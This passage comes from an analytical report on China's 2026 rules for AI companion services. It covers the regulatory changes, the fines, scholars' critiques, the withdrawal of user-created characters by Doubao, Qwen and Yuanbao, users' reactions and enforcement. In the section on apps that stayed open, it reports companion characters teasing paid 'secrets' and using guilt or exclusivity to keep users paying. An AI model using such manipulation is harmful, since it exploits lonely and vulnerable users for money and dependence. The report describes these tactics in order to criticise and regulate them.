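The CAC dropped the ban on simulating an elderly user's relatives. Article 15 instead requires providers to guide older people towards healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. A widow may now talk to a chatbot that imitates her husband, but if a chatbot imitating her son asks her for money, officials will have to rely on item 6 or fraud law.

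### Training data, monitoring and reports

Jeffrey Ding predicted that the CAC would weaken the duty to train on data reflecting the core socialist values, and he was partly right. Article 11 drops the draft's requirements that datasets reflect traditional Chinese culture, which nobody knew how to measure, and that sources be traceable. It still requires data that reflects the core socialist values, along with lawful sources and compliance with laws and regulations.

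The rule on training with users' own conversations changed more, as Singer and Sheehan had thought likely. Under Article 16, providers now need separate consent only for chats that count as sensitive personal information, not all chats. Duan and colleagues still warned clients that the industry's usual opt-out arrangements might have to change. That seems right for companion apps, because a single message can mention both the weather and a cancer diagnosis, so the provider has to either sort the messages or ask everyone for consent.

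The CAC also reduced the explicit duty to monitor feelings. Draft Article 11 required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. Final Article 13 requires them to identify safety risks facing users, and to respond when they find extreme emotions, serious financial loss or a threat to life. Providers will probably keep their monitoring software, since they can hardly find extreme emotions without looking for them. A human no longer has to take over the conversation when a user talks about suicide, but the provider must still intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also now collect emergency contacts from users in general, whereas the draft required them at registration only for minors and the elderly.

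The change to reporting is clearer. Under draft Article 23, a provider that found a major safety risk in a *user* would have had to restrict the user and report to the authorities. Final Article 24 covers major safety risks in the *service*. It requires the provider to restrict functions or stop the service and to keep records, but not to report. Under these rules, the bereaved woman who writes that she wants to be with her son and the unregistered church group she had described would no longer risk being reported.

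But older rules still require providers to report illegal content, so a user who keeps asking for separatist leaflets can still be reported. The deletion mainly benefits people who were a danger only to themselves, the group the draft had served worst.

One draft clause required a new security assessment when a service might affect national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The final version names only the first two, followed by "etc.". The final measures drop the draft's requirement that providers report on how they carry out each article, including the ban on aiming to make users dependent, but they require providers to report on their training data. The assessment still covers crisis handling, complaints, time spent on the service and protection of minors and the elderly. Provincial CAC offices must share information from the reports with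 other departments.

### Fines

The draft had no fines of its own. Article 30 of the final measures introduced them:

| Situation | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Another law or administrative regulation sets a penalty | That penalty applies | That penalty applies |
| No other penalty exists | Warning or public criticism; order to correct | The same, and authorities may make the provider suspend new registrations or other services |
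| The provider refuses to correct, or the case is serious | Order to suspend the service | Order to stop the service; possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| The violation endangers life or health and causes harm | No separate rule | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Latham & Watkins converts the two maximum fines to about $15,000 and $30,000. New York can demand $15,000 for a single day's violation of its AI companion law. The ordinary maximum would have been less than 3% of what users paid the developers of Alien Chat.

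The fines are low because a 2021 State Council notice limits those that departments such as the CAC may create in their own rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation concerns life and health and has harmful consequences. Article 30 allows fines up to both limits. An order to stop the service is a far more serious threat than these fines to a company with a million users.

The low ceiling affects the two kinds of ban differently. For prohibited content, officials can usually turn to a higher-ranking law. Before its latest amendment, the Cybersecurity Law already allowed fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for network operators that failed to deal with illegal information, if they refused to correct the failure or the case was serious. The amendment, in force since January 2026, made the law's penalties heavier. The provision on illegal information was written for material that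 users publish, so applying it to a chatbot's own replies takes some interpretation, but the 2023 measures on generative AI do direct officials to the Cybersecurity Law.

Personal data has even stronger protection, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover in serious cases under the Personal Information Protection Law. No comparable law covers excessive flattery or induced dependence. A company that isolates its users will usually face only the fines in Article 30, unless officials can present the case as consumer fraud or misuse of data.

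### What legal scholars criticise

董 and 汪, the Xiamen University scholars, published the most detailed critique of the final text in Sun Yat-sen University's journal. They propose limiting the rules to services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship, which would make the scope less abstract. This would help the maker of a virtual pet or a talking museum guide. But the owner of a general assistant could argue that companionship is not its main function, even if many people use it for that.

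They also criticise the CAC for deleting the definition of a provider instead of repairing it. Article 11 gives "providers" duties over training data, yet a start-up that rents a model may train nothing. 董 and 汪 would divide providers into those who serve users directly and those who supply the model behind the service. A supplier's liability would depend on what it knew:

- A supplier that could not foresee the use would have only general duties, such as lawful training and basic security.
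- A supplier that knew, or should have known, that its model powered a high-risk companion, and took no reasonable precautions, would be liable to the extent of its fault.
- A supplier that knowingly supported an illegal or clearly dangerous service could be held liable for doing so.

This division is sensible because a model supplier can't see how every customer's companion chatbot says goodbye to users. But it could forbid emotional manipulation in its contracts and cut off customers that ignore the ban, as 董 and 汪 recommend.

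They propose a test that users would take before opening features such as a customised partner, to identify vulnerable users by mental condition as well as age. The test is modelled on the checks that financial firms make before selling risky products. Companies would use the results to adjust the features they offer, but could not use them for advertising or pricing.

董 and 汪 insist that an emergency contact should provide support and not control access, but their proposed clause contradicts this. It would require the contact's consent before an app could provide companionship to a user with a mental health problem, including an adult with depression.

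Cui Jingzi of the Beijing Institute of Technology, in *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), considers the bans on manipulation and psychological control to be principles that still need checkable standards. Cui would start by listing two forbidden designs, making users feel guilty for leaving and using promises of exclusivity to get them to pay. Forbidding the second would restore part of the deleted ban on false promises in a form that an inspector could test. Cui also argues that a provider should not escape liability merely because the user knew the companion was an AI. This is right, because pleas to stay still work on people who know they are talking to software.

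The measures do not give injured users a new right to sue, so those users must sue under contract law, tort law or the rules on personal data. Cui suggests that courts treat the duties in the measures as evidence of the care a provider owed. Users would also need access to chat logs and technical reports that regulators had collected, because the provider holds most of the evidence.

Chen Zihan, also at the Beijing Institute of Technology, is more approving. In *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, Chen (2026) describes Chinese AI law as moving from data and algorithms to content, and now to relationships, so it looks at a product's design as well as its messages. Chen warns against well-meant overreach and praises the measures for giving adults reminders and easy exits instead of forcing them to leave.

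The description fits Articles 10, 18 and 19 better than Article 8. Four of Article 8's seven items prohibit generating particular kinds of content, and the longest is the old list. Only items 5 and 6 are about what a service does to a person over time, and they have the most difficult conditions. The education scholar Yao Rong made a related point in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), published in People's Daily's overseas edition. Yao argued that pop-ups and a minor mode do not prove that a platform has done its duty, and that regulators must also ask whether the product's design encourages dependence.

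### The draft rules on digital virtual humans

On 3 April 2026, a week before it released the final measures, the CAC published another draft on "digital virtual humans". *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) gives their definition as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have a voice, behaviour, a personality and the ability to interact. A person or an algorithm may control them. Virtual newsreaders and singers are typical examples, but an AI girlfriend with an animated face also seems to qualify.

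The list of banned content in the draft rules on digital humans resembles the final Article 8. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) lists threats to national security, subversion, terrorism, extremism, violations of core socialist values, obscenity, gambling and violence among the banned content. Deccan Herald's *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) adds secession and undermining national unity. The CAC was using much the same political language in two sets of rules at once, which suggests that it expanded item 1 to match a standard list, not because AI companions had created a new political danger.

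The digital human draft differs from the final measures on companions because a virtual presenter may speak to millions of people on behalf of its operator. It prohibits disseminating banned content as well as generating it, and gives duties to users, whereas the final measures mention only generating. The digital human draft also keeps a second category from the 2019 content rules, under which providers and users must take steps to prevent sexual innuendo, gore, horror, cruelty and incitement to discrimination. Article 8 of the final measures has no such category for adults, so a companion may still flirt or tell a frightening story.

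Duan and colleagues explain that the measures on companions regulate how an AI interacts with people, while the digital human draft regulates whose identity it uses. The draft therefore has detailed rules on consent to use a person's face and voice, and on the interests of the dead. It also distinguishes between technical suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the content, which is close to the distinction that 董 and 汪 found missing from the companion rules.

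Both texts protect children in a similar way. *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the draft would stop digital humans from offering "virtual intimate relationships" to anyone under 18. *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that comments closed on 6 May. If the CAC adopts the draft, the widow could still talk to a text-only imitation of her husband under the companion rules alone, but if it had his face and voice, its provider would also have to follow the rules on the dead.

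## What companies, users and regulators have done since the rules took effect

Companies made the biggest changes, most of them before the final measures took effect. Between 30 June and 15 July 2026, the companies behind three of China's largest AI assistants removed the feature that let people create and talk to their own characters. The companies called these characters "agents" (智能体), a word that also covers software for looking things up or drafting documents. The withdrawn characters included virtual partners and recreations of dead people, according to the state magazine Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026).

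### The withdrawals from Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao

*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles the terms of each withdrawal from company notices and press reports. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (2026) adds the approximate date of Yuanbao's notice.

| Assistant | Notice | Shutdown | Old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Mid-June | 30 June | Disappeared with the feature; users had to copy or screenshot them first |
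| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 July | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4 July | 10 July for human-like and user-created characters, 15 July for all agents | Access ended at the shutdown; users could copy or export them first |

Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason. Yuan and colleagues could not tell whether Qwen's two dates meant that Alibaba had planned two stages or had changed its schedule. On the afternoon of 15 July, a Beijing News reporter could still open recommended characters in both Doubao and Qwen, though Doubao no longer let anyone create one (*告别“赛博恋人”？*, 2026). Both features were gone by the end of the night.

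ByteDance also pointed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate role-play app. Sixth Tone described the three months until October as time for users to move their data there. But Yuan and colleagues found that Doubao's notice only offered Maoxiang as a place to create new characters and did not promise to transfer old ones. The notice suggested saving chats as screenshots or text, but one user in their study complained that the app had no export option.

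### What the measures required and what companies chose

The final measures do not ban user-created characters, and they let adults have virtual partners. They therefore did not explicitly require ByteDance to remove a 30-year-old's virtual boyfriend. The table compares some of the measures' requirements with what companies did.

| Subject | What the measures require | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
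| Characters created by adults | No general ban | Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao removed them; Maoxiang and Xingye kept them |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | A complete ban | EVE closed to minors; MoMood limited them to English practice and educational characters on handling emotions |
| Age checks | Providers must identify minors | EVE and MoMood checked every adult's identity; some leading apps did not |
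| Closing a service | Advance notice, with no minimum period | Doubao gave 12 days; Qwen gave 6 for human-like characters |
| Chat histories | Users must be able to copy and delete them | Doubao allowed three months after the shutdown; Qwen and Yuanbao allowed none |

The companies have said little about why they went further than the rules required. Someone who works on AI content safety told Southern Metropolis Daily that the new rules called for fresh security assessments, and that the big companies withdrew the features because they had not finished the assessments. This explanation fits the dates, but it comes from one unnamed person. Maoxiang faced the same deadline and stayed open, so ByteDance either could meet the rules there or was willing to take the risk.

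A compliance researcher quoted in the same article suggested that ByteDance was isolating its risk. This seems the best explanation for why Doubao lost its virtual partners. Without them, Doubao has a better claim to the exclusion for work assistants and question-and-answer services, and any trouble over companionship would affect a much smaller app.

Some users suspected that ByteDance wanted to push them towards a product that makes more money. That may also be true, since a company can have both legal and commercial reasons for a decision. Yuan and colleagues warn that the timing alone does not show that the measures caused the withdrawals.

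### Why user-created characters are hard to control

A company can test its own characters before releasing them, but when a user creates one, it gets a name, a description and perhaps a cloned voice, and most of what follows happens in private conversations. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that platforms had too many characters to check one by one, so they shut off access to be safe.

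The older content bans are easier to apply to these characters because a filter can often recognise an obscene description or picture. But after 15 July, the newspaper's reporters still found plenty of sexualised images on an app called Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机), which had already added identity checks. One character was a 16-year-old girl, and another story involved a romance with the user's sister. These were in the app's public library, where a moderator could most easily have found them.

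The user-protection bans are much harder to apply when a character is created, because there may be nothing wrong with it yet. Suppose a woman creates a strict running coach and tells it about her divorce after each run. Two months later, the coach remembers everything she has said and she talks to nobody else. A reviewer who read the original description would have approved the character. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, connected the withdrawals with this combination of long-term memory and a fixed personality. Zhang Linghan described the same problem as "mixing", in which a tool gradually turns into a companion.

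A character's description alone cannot show whether a provider is breaking the ban on virtual relatives and partners for minors, because the ban also depends on the user's age. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) found many characters presented as an older brother, a guardian or a family member under the label "romance", some with tens of thousands of users.

Tian Feng, who runs a technology research institute, argued that user-created characters give a large platform almost unlimited responsibility for reviewing content. In support, Tian claimed that Shanghai alone had removed 14,000 illegal agents. This looks like a mistake, because the CAC gives roughly that figure for AI products of all kinds nationwide. But the argument doesn't depend on the figure, and removing user-created characters is cheaper for a platform than reading the conversations.

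### The apps that stayed open

Many users moved to dedicated companion apps such as Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao, and some app makers bought advertisements to attract them. These apps made changes, mostly for minors. Xingye's minor mode asked for a guardian's name, identity number and phone number, offered few characters, and locked users out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Maoxiang added reminders after two hours. Zhumengdao, which Shanghai's regulator had summoned in 2025, announced on 13 July that it would review existing content, label AI output more clearly and improve its complaints system.

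Beijing Daily's reporters tested several of these apps as the rules took effect and found weak compliance. The notice that a character was an AI often appeared in small pale grey letters that were hard to see against the character's picture, with no further reminder during the chat. When a reporter rang the number that Xingye lists for reporting harmful content, a recording said the line was out of service.

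The payment system they described is more relevant to emotional manipulation. After about ten exchanges with a new Xingye character, the reporter received a message that the "file system" had been updated with new secrets, and an invitation to see whether a new document was about them. Opening it cost 400 "diamonds", or about 4 yuan. Users could also pay 200 diamonds to see a record of a declaration of love, and 250 to 400 for a character's private notes or secret social media account.

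These messages work much like the tactic that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, which was to hint at something they would miss. Xingye also charges users to see the answer. A single 4-yuan purchase would hardly count as damage to a user's lawful rights under the final measures, but many such purchases might. The provider would also have trouble blaming a user who wrote a clingy character, because the provider designed the messages and set the prices.

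MiniMax's prospectus, cited by Beijing Daily, reports that 1.39 million paying users of Xingye and its international version, Talkie, spent $7.56 million on purchases and subscriptions in the first nine months of 2025, or about $5.40 each. Zhang Shule, an entertainment industry analyst, recommended treating such apps like online games, with limits to prevent addiction and clearly priced subscriptions instead of paid surprises.

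### What users wrote on RedNote

Yuan and colleagues studied how people reacted to the withdrawals on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social network popular with young city dwellers. They searched for posts published between 10 April and 10 August 2026, pairing five terms about the event, such as "agent removal", with eleven about companionship or protest. The search found 4,035 posts with images. A language model run on the researchers' own computers classified 1,556 of them as relevant. In a test on 200 posts, its classifications matched human judgement 94.5% of the time.

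The researchers drew 120 posts from these, spread across the periods before, during and after the shutdown. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of the posts were no longer available. They read the remaining 89, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and sorted the content under 21 headings. Two researchers independently coded 30 of the discussions and agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study paraphrases every quotation to protect people's privacy.

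Users who saved their conversations often still lost the companion. Some kept their old accounts in case the characters came back. Others copied descriptions and chat histories to another app, where the character might forget their shared past, invent events, or use loving words without the old warmth. One person described the move as losing a lover a second time, but another found that a transferred companion still talked naturally and remembered details.

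Several users tried to rebuild their companions outside the companion apps. Running a model on their own computers gave them the most control but required equipment and skill, and one person advised to do this replied that they had no computer. Renting access to a company's model was easier, but that company could also withdraw it. Volunteers shared export tools and instructions, and sorted strangers' chat records.

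Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed the measures and compared the companies to students given too little time to finish an exam. Others blamed the companies, often because similar apps had stayed open. One user argued that if the rules had forced Doubao to act, Maoxiang should have faced restrictions too, and called for a boycott of Maoxiang. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was designed for role play. Comparing the two apps is reasonable, but it can't settle who was to blame, because a general assistant and a role-play app may face different risks under the same rules.

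The dispute also divided users. Some Doubao users urged people to leave bad reviews for Maoxiang to pressure ByteDance, and called those who moved there traitors. Maoxiang's users objected that bad reviews would endanger their own companions.

Many people in these discussions rejected the official view of their attachments. Just Security describes the measures as aimed at emotional dependency itself, regardless of what a chatbot says. RedNote users said they had turned to AI because of loneliness, family conflict or distress, and that taking it away left them with even less support. They complained that the restrictions treated adults like children and long relationships like casual use. But many did not oppose regulation. Some would have accepted identity checks, time reminders or reasonable fees, and others asked for longer notice, complete exports, read-only access to old chats and a way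 to appeal.

Most of those requests are compatible with the measures, which already require time reminders, complaint channels and a way to copy chats. Users were therefore often objecting to what the companies had done, even when they blamed the state.

The study can't show how common any of these views were. People who post about losing a companion are probably more upset than those who say nothing, and search terms such as "opposition to agent removal" skew the sample further towards upset users. The researchers could not confirm that every commenter had a companion. Nearly half the missing posts came from after the shutdown, so the study's evidence is weakest on how people adapted. Users of a Chinese social network may also find it safer to criticise ByteDance than the CAC, which could affect whom they blame in public. The study ended two months before Doubao's deadline for saving old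 chats.

### Whether the withdrawals hurt the people the rules protect

For *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), China Newsweek interviewed several people who had lost AI companions. One woman began talking to a character from a television drama when her family life, studies and friendships were going badly and she had nobody else to confide in. She cried when she saw Doubao's notice. Another woman's boyfriend had died in a car accident at the end of June. She copied his voice and entered his history and their memories to make a character that might help her through her grief. Four days after she finished it, she learned that it would be shut down, and she felt she had lost him again.

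The bans on dependence and manipulation are meant to help vulnerable users like these. A few interviews are not enough to show lasting harm, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure anyone's mental health. But the companies had reason to expect distress, because Replika's users grieved after its 2023 changes.

Evidence on long-term use also gives regulators a reason to worry. Beijing Review cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions could ease loneliness but that long use was linked to more anxiety and depression. The link may exist because distressed people use companions more. Even if companions cause harm, that doesn't justify ending them within days. Doctors usually reduce the dose gradually when they think a patient has become dependent on a medicine.

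The official defence mostly concerns the rules themselves. Huang Wenhong, of a government research institute for the information industry, told Science and Technology Daily that the measures set safety limits without holding back custom characters. People's Daily's overseas edition denied that the protections for minors were "one size fits all", noting that they combined a special mode with regular reminders of reality. It also described a mother whose young son talked to an AI late into the night, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Xinhua that users who confuse a chatbot with a person should spend more time with friends and family.

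None of this helps people who have no friends to turn to. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) urged policymakers to look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI, not just deal superficially with its misuse.

The companies could have made the withdrawals gentler without breaking the rules. They had 96 days between the measures' publication and their entry into force, but gave users about two weeks' notice or less. The measures make providers responsible for safety when a service closes, but set no minimum notice period. Article 8's bans cover what a companion does to a user, not what happens when the provider removes the companion. The CAC could easily add a longer notice period, though it would have to weigh this against the ban on virtual partners for minors.

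Some users also lost things they had paid for. By 15 July, Beijing News had found 344 complaints about AI agents on a consumer website, though not all were connected with the new rules. One came from a self-described minor who had bought virtual currency to unlock a companion. The app then restricted romantic characters and pressed the user to change the companion. The ban on virtual partners for minors explains the restriction, but not why the app gave no warning or why the user could find no customer service.

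### What regulators acted on

Regulators were active throughout this period. The table lists the main published actions that concerned companion apps or AI products generally.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Main grounds | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early July | The CAC's campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents | Unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | Mostly content control and registration |
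| By 28 May | The regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn from app stores | A newspaper had reported sexual content and weak protection of minors | Obscenity and protection of minors |
| From late June | The campaign's second phase, including in Shanghai | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake accounts | Mostly state and public order |
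| 20 July | The CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online | AI characters with suggestive or vulgar output, among other things | Obscenity and protection of minors |
| 3 December | A Shanghai court upheld the prison sentences of Alien Chat's developers | Making and disseminating obscene material for profit | Obscenity |

The CAC's statement of 6 July 2026 reports the first campaign's results, including the removal of over six million pieces of information and action against 26,000 accounts, but mentions neither dependence nor emotional manipulation. Those figures predate the new measures, so they show what regulators were used to looking for, not how they have applied the new bans. Jiemian's *上海深入整治AI应用乱象，严防技术滥用侵害未成年人* (2026) reports that Shanghai's regulator had been working on the second phase since late June.

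EchoMe was removed after an investigation by Southern Metropolis Daily, whose reporters tested several companion apps in April and May. They found that users could skip the minor mode with one tap, and that some apps pushed users to pay for intimate scenes. The second finding comes close to emotional manipulation, but the regulator said in its published response only that it had told the company to withdraw and correct the app, so it's unclear how much the pressure to pay influenced its decision. EchoMe was still missing from app stores on 21 July.

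The July campaign for minors comes closest to enforcing the newer bans. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), the campaign's second phase was to check whether modes for minors contained features that easily cause addiction, such as prompts to send paid gifts or vote for favourites. Like the measures, the campaign treats a product's design as a possible harm. However, it covers only services for children and is not specific to human-like AI.

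Searches of the news up to early December 2026 found no published fine under the new measures, and no summons, removal, fine or court case that relied on emotional manipulation, induced dependence or damage to relationships. The searches may have missed some actions, because coverage after August is thin and local regulators do not publish everything they do. A few months is also a short time to build a case about dependence, which may itself take months to develop. But the published record since July resembles the one from before the draft, when regulators acted against companion apps mainly over sexual content.

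### Standards and the situation in November 2026

Regulators also lack a way to measure the newer harms, which Zhang Linghan called the greatest difficulty in applying the measures. In July, there was no numerical standard for "inducing addiction" or for when a provider must intervene in a user's distress. Providers may interrupt users who are merely sad, or wait too long and miss a crisis.

On the day the measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Xinhua that the next steps included supporting standards. Fan also encouraged companies to test products in a "sandbox", a controlled setting for AI services. In August, Xin Yanyan told an interviewer from Fudan University that the principles still had to become product rules that engineers could carry out and auditors could check.

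Some of these rules would be fairly easy to write. An inspector could count how many exchanges pass before an app first offers a paid secret and how often it repeats the offer, and check whether it repeats the offer more often to people who have just said they are lonely. Dependence is harder to measure, because two people may both talk to a companion for three hours a day, one after dinner with friends and the other instead of seeing friends.

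Demand for AI companionship has continued after the withdrawals. The robot maker UBTech has launched a humanoid robot for emotional companionship and says it treats the measures as its minimum standard. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (5 November 2026) cites a Tencent survey in which 98% of respondents were willing to try AI companionship. Tencent sells AI services, and the article does not describe the respondents, so the figure may well be too high for the population as a whole.

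China Daily's interviews show how hard it is to separate AI companions from AI tools. A 23-year-old doctoral student used AI as an assistant for study and daily life, but also told it worries he had never shared with his family, and was happy to spend more than ten hours a day with it. A 27-year-old office worker in Beijing had become so dependent on a chatbot that she felt anxious whenever she could not reach it. She recognised the problem and went back to a counsellor. Removing custom characters from Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao probably did little for people like them, because neither needed such a character to become attached.
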